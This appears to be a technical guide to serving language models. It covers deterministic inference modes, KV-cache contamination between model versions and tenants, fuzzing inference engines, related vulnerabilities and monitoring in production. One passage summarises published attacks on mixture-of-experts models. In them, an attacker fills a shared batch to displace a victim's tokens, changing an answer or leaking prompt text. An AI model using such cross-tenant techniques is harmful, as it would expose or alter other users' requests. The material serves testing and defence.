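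To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The ordinary kernels produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

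Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 55 seconds with the first implementation of the new kernels. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

### What deterministic modes offer and cost now

Both vLLM and SGLang have since added a *deterministic mode*, which an operator turns on when starting the server. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature beta. vLLM's mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, on AMD's Instinct GPUs and on some Intel hardware. An earlier edition of the page said it required newer NVIDIA chips such as the H100. The mode also covers adapters. Normally, vLLM's kernel for an adapter's first multiplication adds partial results with *atomic* operations, whose order depends on which processor finishes first. In deterministic mode, the kernel divides the sum into eight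 fixed parts and adds them in a fixed order.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention backends, which are interchangeable sets of attention kernels. Two of them work with the prefix cache in deterministic mode, but FlashInfer does not, so an operator who chooses it loses cache reuse as well as speed. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so that an answer can be repeated even when its words are chosen randomly.

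LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports how well the mode worked at its release. In 50 trials that mixed prompts of different lengths, one prompt type produced 18 different answers in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The cost varies much more between tests:

| Engine | Test | Cost of deterministic mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
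| vLLM, first version | 1,000 short answers, 8B model | 62% more time | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang, 2025 | 256 requests, 8B model | 24% to 55% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang 0.5.3 | 4,096 requests, 8B model | 24% to 36% lower throughput | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM 0.25.0 | 300 requests, three large models | Up to 74% lower throughput | Zhao and colleagues |

A percentage increase in time is not directly comparable with a percentage fall in throughput. A 62% increase in time equals a 38% fall in throughput, while a 74% fall in throughput means the work takes almost four times as long. The models and workloads also differ, so the figures do not show which engine is faster in deterministic mode.

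Users may notice a much larger slowdown on a busy server. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.15 seconds in SGLang's normal mode and 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, the medians were 2.84 and 10.6 seconds. The server was closer to its limit in deterministic mode, so requests waited longer in the queue.

Deterministic mode also applies to the whole batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The mode cut throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, which slowed the other ten requests too. An operator can avoid this by sending requests that need repeatable answers to a separate pool of servers that runs in deterministic mode.

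LLM-42, a research system by Gond and colleagues, reduces the slowdown in another way. It generates tokens with ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups, but only for requests that require deterministic output. It keeps the tokens that match, discards the rest, and replaces the cached vectors with the recomputed ones. In the test with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second.

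CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed because most ordinary kernels then give a request the same result at any position in the batch. It processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to 256 places with dummy tokens. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's deterministic mode. However, the dummy tokens waste computation when traffic is light. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when it padded batches beyond 64 places. It therefore suits large offline jobs better than a chat service.

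None of these methods guarantees the same answer on a different kind of GPU, with a different engine release, or with the model spread over a different number of GPUs. An operator should also check hardware support by running the engine's determinism tests on the exact machines it plans to use. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on L4 GPUs with batch invariance turned on but passed on other hardware.

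Few services need this mode. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It can also help reinforcement learning, where the generating server and the trainer should assign the same probabilities to each token. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway when these probabilities differed and nothing corrected for the difference. Training ran smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, but also when they differed and the trainer applied the kind of correction described earlier for weight updates.

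### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding depends on the size of the batch but not on what the other requests contain. In some *mixture-of-experts* models, the content of those requests can also affect a request's output. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with several, called *experts*, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so each token passes through 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters.

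Tokens do not spread evenly, so some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

C × kT / n,

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, n the number of experts, and C the *capacity factor*. With 96 tokens, two experts per token and eight experts, each expert receives 24 tokens on average. A capacity factor of 1.6 raises the limit to 38.

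Suppose an expert has room for two more tokens, and the law firm and the bank each have two tokens for it. If the engine assigns the law firm's tokens first, the bank's tokens continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution. The bank would have received a different result if the law firm had sent nothing. Separate caches and complete cache keys do not prevent this, because it happens within a single step.

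The limit is a compromise that comes from training. *MegaBlocks* (2022) reports that dropping tokens noticeably reduced the quality of trained models, while raising the capacity factor took more computation and memory.

Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit the capacity limit. They added such a limit to Mixtral and asked the model to solve 1 + 1. By filling the other seven places in the batch with chosen text, they displaced one of the prompt's tokens, and the most likely answer changed from "2" to "1". The attacker had to control the order of the batch and put the victim's prompt last. The attack failed at capacity factors of 2 or more, and it did not affect Mixtral's default implementation, which has no capacity limit.

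Later that year, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that displacement could also leak text. The researchers used a routing method in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch, and recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words from a two-layer model. Their attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the batch, and could have the victim's text processed repeatedly. The researchers called the attack infeasible against real systems.

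Current evidence suggests vLLM does not displace tokens in this way for the main open models. Its list of models verified for batch invariance includes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would lose that property if tokens reached an expert's limit. Zhao and colleagues also obtained identical answers from DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Qwen model whether they ran 32 prompts individually or together, mostly with ordinary kernels. This evidence is indirect, and the answers in their test were at most eight tokens long, so the test might not have filled any expert.

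Limits have not disappeared altogether. *DiFR* (2025) still lists them among the reasons a token's result can depend on the rest of the batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding them during inference, because one overloaded expert can hold up the whole layer. A limit reduces this delay but lets requests affect one another's answers. Operators who serve several tenants should therefore accept the delay and run without a limit, and should check custom engines for a capacity or token-dropping setting. Hayes and colleagues found that shuffling the batch or raising the limit made their attack fail, but only removing the limit rules out displacement.

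Removing it doesn't remove the effect of rounding. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can send a token to the other expert, which changes the result by much more than the last digit.

### Competition for computation and cache space

Delays are a more common problem than changed answers. An engine has a *token budget* for each step, which the running requests share. Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens, a step takes 0.1 seconds, and 100 conversations are generating text. They use one token each per step, which leaves 1,948 for prefill. If someone then submits a 100,000-token report and the engine serves prompts strictly in order of arrival, the report takes up the prefill budget for 52 steps. A student who asks a short question just afterwards waits about 5 seconds before the engine starts processing it.

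A *quota* could limit the report's adapter to half of the prefill budget, or 974 tokens per step. The student's question then fits into the next step, while the report takes 103 steps, or about 10 seconds. The quota should count tokens, because a limit on the number of requests counts the report and the question equally.

Cache space needs its own quota because a request occupies memory for as long as it runs. If a server for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 100 GB left for its KV cache, it can hold 38 conversations of 8,000 tokens. Two requests of 128,000 tokens take 84 GB and leave room for only six such conversations. If the running requests outgrow the remaining space, the engine may have to interrupt one, discard its cache and recompute it later. CoRun prevents this by starting a request only when the cache has room for its maximum permitted length, but this leaves some memory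 unused when answers are shorter than the maximum.

Long prompts also push other tenants' prefixes out of the cache. A burst of law firm contracts may evict the bank's instructions, and the next bank customer then waits for a full prefill. According to vLLM (2026), its integration with Mooncake Store keeps prefixes in a distributed pool beyond GPU memory and applies retention policies to them. Such a pool makes eviction less disruptive, but tenants still compete for space in it. Each version or tenant therefore needs a guaranteed share there as well, particularly during a rollout, when correct keys can double the storage for common prefixes.

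*Priorities* determine which requests run first when there is not enough capacity for all of them. An operator might rank customers' questions above an overnight job that summarises documents. If customers keep the server full, however, the job may never run, so the scheduler should reserve a small share of capacity for it or raise a request's priority as it waits. In a trial release, requests to both versions need the same priority so that scheduling does not skew the comparison of their response times.

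*Separate queues* prevent one tenant's burst of requests from filling the line ahead of everyone else. The scheduler takes requests from each queue in turn, so the student's question waits behind other questions to her assistant but not behind a hundred reports sent to another assistant. The requests still run in one batch, so separate queues make waiting fairer but don't affect rounding or expert limits.

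A *separate pool* gives a version its own servers and removes all these effects, but it leaves capacity idle, as described earlier. A GPU partition does much the same on a smaller scale. Before adopting either, the operator can set quotas and then measure how much one long request still delays the others.

### Which arrangement to choose

| Situation | Arrangement | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
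| Chat and other uses where small changes in wording are harmless | Ordinary batching | Deterministic modes cost too much for little benefit |
| Several adapters with uneven traffic | Ordinary batching with token and cache quotas and a queue for each adapter | Limits delays while the adapters share one base model |
| A trial that compares two versions over many answers | Ordinary batching, on the same hardware and with similar batch sizes | Otherwise, part of the difference comes from the serving conditions |
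| Debugging, regression tests, or audits that must reproduce an answer exactly | Deterministic mode in a separate pool | Other requests do not pay for it; hardware and engine release must stay fixed |
| Reinforcement learning | Deterministic mode if the usual correction is not enough | Training may also run smoothly with the correction alone |
| A mixture-of-experts model with a limit on tokens per expert, shared by several tenants | No limit, or separate servers for each tenant | Deterministic addition does not stop one request from displacing another's tokens |
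| Guaranteed response times that quotas cannot maintain | Separate servers for each version | Requests in one process still compete for computation and memory |
| Tenants whose requests must not affect one another at all | Separate servers for each tenant | Even with correct caches, a shared batch links their speed and rounding |

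## Testing for contamination before release

Most tests of a language model send one prompt to a server and grade the answer. Contamination takes at least two requests, one that leaves state behind and another that reuses it. Suppose the bank's operator starts a server with the new checkpoint and runs 500 test questions on it. The server reads only cache entries it wrote itself, so the tests pass even if the cache keys don't distinguish between versions. The fault first appears on release day, when the server joins a shared cache tier that the old version has filled.

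Other faults appear only when requests overlap. An engine may handle a long contract and a short question correctly one after the other, but fail when it reuses the contract's memory for the question while a third request is starting. Brachfeld (2026), in a University of Maryland article about such faults, notes that users who see the resulting output often assume the model is hallucinating. Their complaints may then go to the people who train the model instead of the people who run the servers.

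An operator therefore needs controlled comparisons, which change one thing between two servers, as well as load tests, which send many requests at once.

### The test matrix

Song and colleagues ran each of their SGLang comparisons in five phases, with a new server process for each phase. An operator can copy the arrangement:

1. A server with the retriever's configuration answers the test prompts with the shared store off. Its answers are the reference.
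2. The seeder processes the same prompts under the other configuration and fills an empty store.
3. The retriever processes the prompts and loads whatever its cache keys match.
4. A server with the retriever's configuration writes its own entries.
5. Another server with that configuration reads them back.

The read-back at the end shows whether the store works at all. If it loads nothing, the absence of foreign state in the retriever's earlier loads doesn't show that the versions are isolated, because the store may be down or the prompts may be shorter than one chunk. The read-back succeeded in 25 of the researchers' 26 runs. The random adapter handles described earlier caused the one failure.

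For the bank's update, the matrix could look like this:

| What differs | Seeder | Retriever | What the retriever should load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New checkpoint | New checkpoint | Every full chunk |
| Checkpoint | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint, same model name | Nothing |
| Weight precision | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Nothing |
| KV format | bfloat16 | 8-bit | Nothing, and the request must finish |
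| Adapter weights | First release | Second release, same name and path | Nothing |
| Adapter path | One copy of the file | The same file in another folder | Every full chunk |
| Tenant | The bank's salt | The law firm's salt | Nothing |

The two rows that expect a hit matter as much as the others, because an engine with random keys would pass all the rest.

Each row needs a run in both directions, because after a rollback the old version reads state that the new one wrote. The harm also occurs in both directions. When Song and colleagues let the standard version of their review classifier load state from the version with the opposite rule, the standard version's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

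The operator should check how many tokens the retriever loaded from the store before checking its answers. The earlier memo test with mixed weight precisions showed that answers are a weak way to detect contamination. If the engine doesn't report loaded tokens, the operator can train two small test adapters on opposite rules, as the researchers did, and put the text that decides the answer in the shared prefix.

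Each comparison also needs a fresh store. In one experiment, Song and colleagues added only the adapter or only the salt to the cache key, then sent requests that differed in both. Either field alone should have prevented a match, but the retriever still loaded 16 tokens. Earlier requests from the same retriever had used that store, so those tokens could have been its own prompt template. When the researchers repeated the adapter test with a fresh store, the retriever loaded none. They did not determine where the tokens in the salt test came from.

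Changing one factor at a time shows which field is missing, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only when two factors change together. A final row should therefore change everything at once. When the researchers did this with twelve prompts of 360 tokens, all twelve received foreign state under the old keys and none did under the corrected ones.

### The differential omission test

The matrix shows what a server loads. A *differential omission test*, also by Song and colleagues, examines the cache key itself and so checks the provenance contract directly. The tester holds the tokens x and the configuration c fixed, changes one field d to a new value v′, and reports a fault if

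KV(x, c) ≠ KV(x, c[d → v′]) and Key(x, c) = Key(x, c[d → v′]).

Here c[d → v′] is the same configuration with only field d changed. In the toy model, the old checkpoint stores the number 1.0 for a token and the new one stores 1.1. If both entries have the cache key

support-assistant · GPU 0 of 2 · bfloat16 · 9f3a,

the state differs while the key does not, so the test reports that the key omits the checkpoint. With the worker digests a41c and d205 in the keys, the second condition fails and the test reports nothing. A salt never changes the stored vectors, so for that field the tester replaces the first condition with the question of whether the two configurations may share.

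The test can run offline on one machine, without an inference engine. A model processes the text on a CPU with 32-bit numbers, and a program compares the keys and values layer by layer. Two runs of the same configuration give bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference must come from the changed field.

The researchers tried this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They supplied five candidate fields, one of which was the *rotary base*, a setting that affects how the model encodes the positions of tokens. With a cache key made from tokens alone, the test reported all five as missing. The researchers had deliberately left the rotary base out of their corrected key, and the test reported only that field as missing. Once they added it, the test reported no missing fields.

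The largest change in any stored number was 1.03 for the adapter, 2.14 for the checkpoint and 6.54 for the weight precision. Yet precision had harmed answers the least in the accuracy tests. Those tests used different set-ups, but the contrast suggests that an operator should not rank faults by how much the stored numbers change.

The in-engine form tests the software that will actually run. Two servers that differ in one field cache the same documents in one store, and a checker looks for *pages* (the store's units of cached state) that have the same key but different bytes. One such page is enough to show that the key omits a field. When the researchers left the checkpoint out of the key, 42 of 45 pages collided. All 45 collided when they left out the KV format, and 42 of 43 when they left out the adapter. Restoring the missing field eliminated the collisions in each case.

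Two identical GPU servers can also write slightly different bytes if their batches differ, because the cache stores rounded results. Before trusting the checker, the operator should run it on two identically configured servers, sending the documents one at a time, and confirm that it reports no collisions.

The test has a serious limitation because it can check only the fields on its list. If nobody had thought of the rotary base, the test would have passed a key that omitted it. A pass also applies only to the values tested, so comparing 16-bit and 8-bit weights does not establish that the key identifies 4-bit weights. The engine's launch options are a good source of fields to test. The operator can add any option that would change the vectors if its value changed, or whose effect on them is unclear.

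### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

Even a correct cache key cannot prevent contamination if the engine reads the wrong block of memory. Such errors often depend on timing that a tester would not think to write a test for. Testers can look for them by *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating large numbers of unusual inputs and watching how the software reacts.

Brachfeld describes GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer), which a University of Maryland team led by the doctoral student Yunze Zhao built for inference engines. An ordinary fuzzer varies one input, such as a file. GRIEF varies a *timed trace*, which lists many requests and when each one starts or stops. A short trace might contain these events:

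- At 0 ms, the law firm sends a 4,000-token contract.
- At 3 ms, a bank customer sends a 60-token question.
- At 40 ms, the law firm disconnects.
- At 41 ms, another bank customer sends a question with the same standing instructions.

Every request in the trace is valid. GRIEF changes their order, timing, prompt lengths, adapters or disconnections, runs the new trace, and uses feedback from the run to guide further changes.

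GRIEF checks for crashes and hangs, severe slowdowns, and answers that change without any error. When a check reports a problem, GRIEF replays the trace under controlled conditions and compares the tokens' log-probabilities before confirming the problem. The most precise checks need access to the engine's internal records. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, can supply part of this. According to NVIDIA, it emits events when it stores, removes or updates a cache block.

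The team reports finding 15 vulnerabilities, with two CVE numbers (public identifiers for security flaws), in its early tests of vLLM and SGLang. Brachfeld, writing in July 2026, reports 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE numbers. The difference may reflect later additions, since CVE numbers often come after the first report. In both accounts, the engines' developers confirmed ten vulnerabilities, so ten is the safer figure.

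### What GRIEF found

GRIEF crashed SGLang after about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces, on one H100 GPU. The trace that caused the crash had 53 events. Eleven requests to the base model arrived together, with about 35,000 prompt tokens in total. Requests for two adapters joined the same queue, with prompts of widely varying lengths, and six requests for one of the adapters arrived within a few milliseconds. SGLang could handle each of these conditions separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually loaded. A batch then exceeded the engine's adapter limit, and an internal check stopped the server.

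Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server's log was little help because it showed mostly normal batches and successful responses until just before the crash. An operator who runs load tests should therefore save the exact timing of every request. The crash also shows why internal checks are useful, since an engine without one might have kept serving requests with an incorrect list of adapters.

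In another test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server running a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The median time to first token was 12.1 ms over 3,618 requests. Then a ninth client began sending valid requests, one at a time, that each asked for multiple completions. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, and their median wait was 18.8 seconds, about 1,550 times the earlier median. After the ninth client stopped, the median fell to 12.2 ms.

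The token quotas described earlier would probably not have helped, because a scheduler cannot enforce a quota while it is not running. A trace showed that the operating system kept suspending the engine's main loop while the GPU sat idle between steps. The test used a very small model, for which GPU steps are short and CPU work takes up a large share of the time, so the factor of 1,550 may not carry over to large models. A load test should still measure how long bystanders wait and record both CPU and GPU use.

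The team also ran school mathematics problems on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, first alone, then alongside an ordinary request, and then alongside a request designed to trigger a suspected cache fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her own mother. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when it ran alone. It answered 63 in all ten when it ran alongside the triggering request, because it left out the friend's 24 outfits. The text was fluent, and the server reported no error.

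Some of the changed scores are less convincing. In a problem about chicken feed, the model found the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until the output was cut off. The grading program then took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, although the model never concluded that. An operator should read a sample of the changed answers before deciding how serious a fault is.

Brachfeld also reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The mathematics experiment does not demonstrate such a leak. When the team replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical, so nothing from the trigger's text had reached them. A different fault must have caused any leak of prompts. An operator can test for leaks by putting a unique random phrase in each tenant's prompts and searching every other tenant's answers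 for it.

### Separating near-ties from faults

A changed answer under load may only reflect rounding, as the previous section explained. Log-probabilities help to tell the difference. At the first token where two answers differ, let a be the token that the isolated server chose and b the token that the loaded server chose. The isolated server's preference for a is

gap = log p(a) − log p(b).

Rounding could have reversed the order if the gap is tiny, but it is an unlikely cause if the gap is large. To set the boundary, the operator compares isolated runs with runs alongside harmless requests and records the largest change in the gap.

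Suppose this *noise limit* is 0.08 for the bank's assistant. For one question, the isolated server gives "Yes" a probability of 0.48 and "No" 0.46. The gap is log(0.48 / 0.46) ≈ 0.04, using natural logarithms. This is below the limit, so the two answers are nearly tied, and a "No" under load counts as a near-tie. For another question, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.02. The gap is log(0.97 / 0.02) ≈ 3.88, almost 50 times the noise limit. If the loaded server answers "No" to this question, the operator should replay the trace and treat the result as a fault if it happens again.

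A near-tie does not rule out contamination, because stale state can also change a close decision. The change in the gap is more informative than the chosen token. Suppose the second question still gets "Yes" under load, but with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.18. The gap has fallen by 2.39 to 1.49. That change is far above the noise limit, but a test that compared only text would miss it.

This comparison works only up to the first token that differs, because after that the two servers continue from different text. To check later tokens, the operator can give both servers the reference answer and compare the probabilities they assign to each token in it.

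### A disputed case

The fault behind the mathematics experiment is listed as CVE-2026-7141, and its status shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. GCVE (2026) classes it as a use of uninitialised memory in vLLM up to version 0.19.0, but the entry, last updated in August 2026, still marks the flaw's existence as disputed. The proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party suggested that rounding differences from ordinary batching could explain the changed answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) also marks the flaw as disputed and rates its severity as low.

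The Maryland team's main evidence for a real fault is that an ordinary neighbouring request left the answers unchanged, while the trigger changed them every time. However, the trigger may have produced a batch of a different shape. The team also found that the trigger's wording made no difference, which rules out copied text but is equally consistent with rounding. The evidence shows that one request can change another's answer, but not whether stale memory is the cause.

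vLLM's deterministic mode offers a way to find out. If the answers stop changing when the operator turns it on, rounding is the likely cause. If they still change, something else is wrong, provided the mode works on that hardware.

One vLLM bug persisted in this test. The vLLM contributor parasol-aser describes a report in which 20 runs at temperature 0 gave up to seven different answers when prompts of different lengths ran together. Turning on deterministic mode did not help, nor did turning off the prefix cache or clearing recycled blocks.

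The contributor traced the problem to the *block table*, in which each row lists the cache blocks of one running request. Suppose a long request uses blocks 7, 12, 30 and 41, and a short request with blocks 5 and 9 then takes over its row. vLLM overwrites only the first two entries, so the row now reads 5, 9, 30, 41, and the last two entries still point to the earlier request's blocks. The proposed fix clears these leftover entries.

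### Faults in the engines' own bug records

Public bug records contain more faults that a single request cannot reveal. In AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, a vLLM contributor describes a gap between looking up a cached block and reserving it. When the scheduler handles several waiting requests in one step, another request can take the block during that gap. The first request then reads a block that no longer holds its prefix. The cache key was correct when the engine looked it up, so neither the matrix nor the omission test would detect this fault. The fix was an open proposal, so the contributor's diagnosis is not an established cause.

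Memory may need clearing even where a request should ignore its contents. AjAnubolu's *[Bugfix] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, another open proposal aimed at the disputed CVE, addresses the unused space at the end of a partly filled block. Attention kernels may cancel unused positions by multiplying them by zero. This works for ordinary numbers, but old data can include NaN ("not a number"), and zero times NaN is still NaN. One leftover value can then spoil the whole result. A test for this fault should first fill the cache with varied requests, because a freshly started server may have no harmful leftovers.

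thorjohnsen (2025) fixed synchronisation errors in TensorRT-LLM that could corrupt cache blocks as they moved between levels of memory. The project merged the fix on 2 December 2025. Another change by thorjohnsen, from February 2026, added an optional salt to the block key that the engine converts into bytes for storage or transmission. The omission test would catch a missing salt if the tester examined the key both before and after conversion.

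Some faults affect everyone on a server. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* describes a fault in *speculative decoding* in vLLM before version 0.24.0. In this technique, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Certain mixtures of valid requests could make the engine select a token number just past the end of the vocabulary, which it later turned into −1 and wrote back into its own state. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* states that the resulting crash cut off all clients until the worker restarted.

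Concurrency can also defeat a safety check. According to releasealert.dev, one check on uploaded data in vLLM releases before 0.26.0 relied on a setting shared by the whole process. Parts of a request processed at the same time could change the setting for one another, which let invalid data through. The same site lists a flaw, fixed in version 0.27.0, that involved a partial or complete copy of another user's result.

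A much simpler comparison exposed an older vLLM bug, reported for version 0.5.0.post1. A team noticed that its evaluation scores fell when it turned on prefix caching (hibukipanim, in *[Bug]: prefix-caching*). It then ran two servers with the same small model, one with the cache and one without, and compared their answers. Any operator can run this test in an afternoon without access to the engine's internals. The test should use realistic traffic, since the team first noticed the problem in its evaluation scores.

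### Pass and fail criteria

The operator should set the criteria before running the tests, so that an awkward result does not become a reason to relax them.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix rows that must stay apart | No foreign tokens, and every answer finishes and matches the reference | Any foreign token, even with a correct answer; any empty answer or hang |
| Matrix rows that should share | Every full chunk loads | Nothing loads |
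| Omission test | No equal keys with different state | One colliding page |
| Overlapping requests | Changes in log-probability stay within the noise limit | A larger change that returns on replay |
| Random phrases | Each phrase appears only in its owner's answers | One phrase in another tenant's answer |
| Delay and availability | Bystanders' waiting times stay within the service's limit | A longer wait, or any crash from valid requests |

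Song and colleagues applied the first criterion in their tests and did not count an empty or failed response as safe. This matters most for a KV format mismatch, which can leave a request hanging.

A suspicious result that does not return on replay is inconclusive. Timing faults may appear only once in many runs, so the operator needs to repeat the replay many times. If a fault occurs in 1% of replays, the probability of missing it in 100 independent replays is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 replays it is about 5%. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replays will probably not appear in either case, and only monitoring in production is likely to find it.

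### What to repeat after an engine upgrade

A pass applies to one release. SGLang's handling of salts improved between releases, but an upgrade can just as easily introduce a fault as remove one. The operator should repeat the following on a test cluster, with the same GPUs, attention kernels, adapters and cache settings as in production:

1. **Measure the noise limit again.** New kernels may round differently, and an old limit could hide a fault or raise false alarms.
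2. **Run the whole matrix in both directions.** This includes the rows that should share, because a changed key can stop the cache from working without causing an error.
3. **Update the omission test.** The operator adds every new launch option that might affect the stored vectors.
4. **Replay the saved traces.** These should cover every fault the operator has seen, plus public bugs that its configuration could trigger. A fixed bug can come back.
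5. **Fuzz the new release.** GRIEF's two-minute crash shows that even a short run can be worthwhile, but a quiet night of fuzzing does not prove that the engine has no faults.
6. **Repeat the tests between tenants.** The timing test described earlier shows whether one account can still detect another's prompts.

A new connector, GPU driver or attention backend needs the same tests, even if the engine's version number has not changed. The block-table bug, for example, appeared with the FlashInfer backend, so a test on another backend might have missed it.

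## Finding contamination in a running service

Tests before release can miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests. After release, the operator has to notice contamination among ordinary complaints, find its cause, and work out which customers it affected. This is much easier if the servers recorded the right details before anyone suspected a fault.

### What to record with every response

Suppose the bank discovers in November that its old and new assistants shared cache keys for three days in October. The stale entries have since left the cache, and the same questions now get clean answers. If the servers did not record which entries each answer used, the bank cannot tell which customers received a contaminated answer. It has to review every answer from those three days or warn everyone.

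A record that prevents this could have these fields:

| Field | Example | Question nobody can answer later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Router's choice | New version | Did the request reach the version the operator intended? |
| Weights, precision and KV format in use | Worker digest d205 | Which version wrote this answer? |
| Adapter actually in the slot | Hash of its weights | Did another customer's adapter run? |
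| Server, GPU type, engine release and kernels | Server 14, H100, release 0.27 | Did the fault begin with one machine or one upgrade? |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 5512 | Would a correct server have chosen the same words? |
| Source of each cache hit | 512 tokens from the shared tier | Did the answer depend on stored state at all? |
| Provenance of each entry | Written by a41c for the bank | Whose state did the answer use? |
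| Start, end and cancellation times | Cancelled after 41 ms | Which requests overlapped with this one? |

The provenance of an entry has to come from a label that the writing server stored with it. If the reading server infers provenance from a cache key that omits the checkpoint, it cannot detect the old version's state. The engine's own counters cannot replace the label. For example, need_to_load, which Song and colleagues used, counts the tokens a request loaded from the shared store but does not identify which server wrote them.

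A new server can build entries on top of stale ones, so each entry should include the digests of all the servers that contributed to its prefix.

Fingerprinting adds little time. Song and colleagues measured 12.7 microseconds to compute a request's digest and 0.06 seconds to hash a 40 MB adapter that the server had read before. Fingerprinting a checkpoint's metadata took only 0.1 ms, but it may miss a change to the weights that doesn't alter the metadata, so hashing the contents is safer.

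These records are sensitive even without the text of the prompts. Someone with access to them and a copy of the redundancy letter could hash the letter and look for a match. The operator should use a keyed hash for the tokens and limit who can search the records.

### Probes in live traffic

Records help only when someone has a reason to look at them. Operators can get that reason from probes, which are test requests they send through the same entry point that customers use.

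The simplest probe is a fixed prompt with a known answer for each version. The bank's probe could give the real standing instructions, then ask what a three-day overdraft of 50 euros costs. Suppose the old version misreads the rule and answers "10 euros", while the new one correctly answers "nothing". If a probe meant for the new version returns "10 euros", it has either reached the wrong server or loaded stale state, and the operator can tell which from the response record. The operator has to update the expected answers with every release.

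A probe must fill at least one chunk to test a shared tier. Repeating the same probe on one server adds little, because the server has the prefix in its local cache after the first attempt. The operator should vary the prefixes and send probes to every server, especially any that has just started.

The random-phrase test for leaks can also be run in production, using *marker strings*. A test account with no real customers sends these phrases, which should contain no instructions or personal data so that they do no harm if they leak. The search for them should cover the answers, chat titles and emails that other accounts receive. Markers can reveal copied text, but not answers altered by stale state.

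The third kind of probe replays a random sample of real requests on an isolated server with the same version and an empty cache. The operator then checks whether the log-probabilities differ from the original ones by more than the noise limit from the release tests. If the prompts are confidential, the isolated server can replay them immediately and keep only the scores.

### Replaying answers with the same random seed

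When a model picks its words at random, two correct servers can give different answers. *DiFR* describes a method that removes most of this freedom. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T the temperature and g_i the noise. The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce it.

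Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.5 for "No", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so a correct server picks "No". If the server returns "Yes", a checker with the seed finds that its total is 0.3 too low, which is far more than rounding would normally explain. Without the seed, the checker would find "Yes" plausible because it has the higher score. In the published tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the server and the checker.

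The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens, but it needed up to a few thousand to detect an 8-bit KV cache in Llama 3.1 8B. The checker processes the finished answer in a single prefill. Prefill often has three to five times the throughput of decode, so replaying 1% of traffic should take well under 1% of the service's capacity.

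Mixed hardware makes small faults harder to detect. When a test of a mixture-of-experts model accepted output from both A100 and H200 GPUs as correct, ordinary differences between the two GPU types partly hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Operators with several GPU types should therefore replay each answer on the type that produced it.

These results concern faults that affect every request. If contamination affects one request in a hundred, an average over thousands of tokens will hide it, so the operator should score each request separately and examine the highest scores.

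### How many probes are enough

Suppose a fault affects a share p of requests, and each affected probe is certain to reveal it. The probability that n independent probes all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, the operator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

In Song and colleagues' constructed traffic, the lower rate at which servers loaded another version's state was 1.5%. At that rate, the calculation gives 198.2, which rounds up to 199 probes. In their four-server fleet with evenly spread requests, the rate was 10%, which gives 28.4, or 29 probes.

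Most probes are less reliable than this. If an affected probe reveals the fault only with probability r, the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pr).

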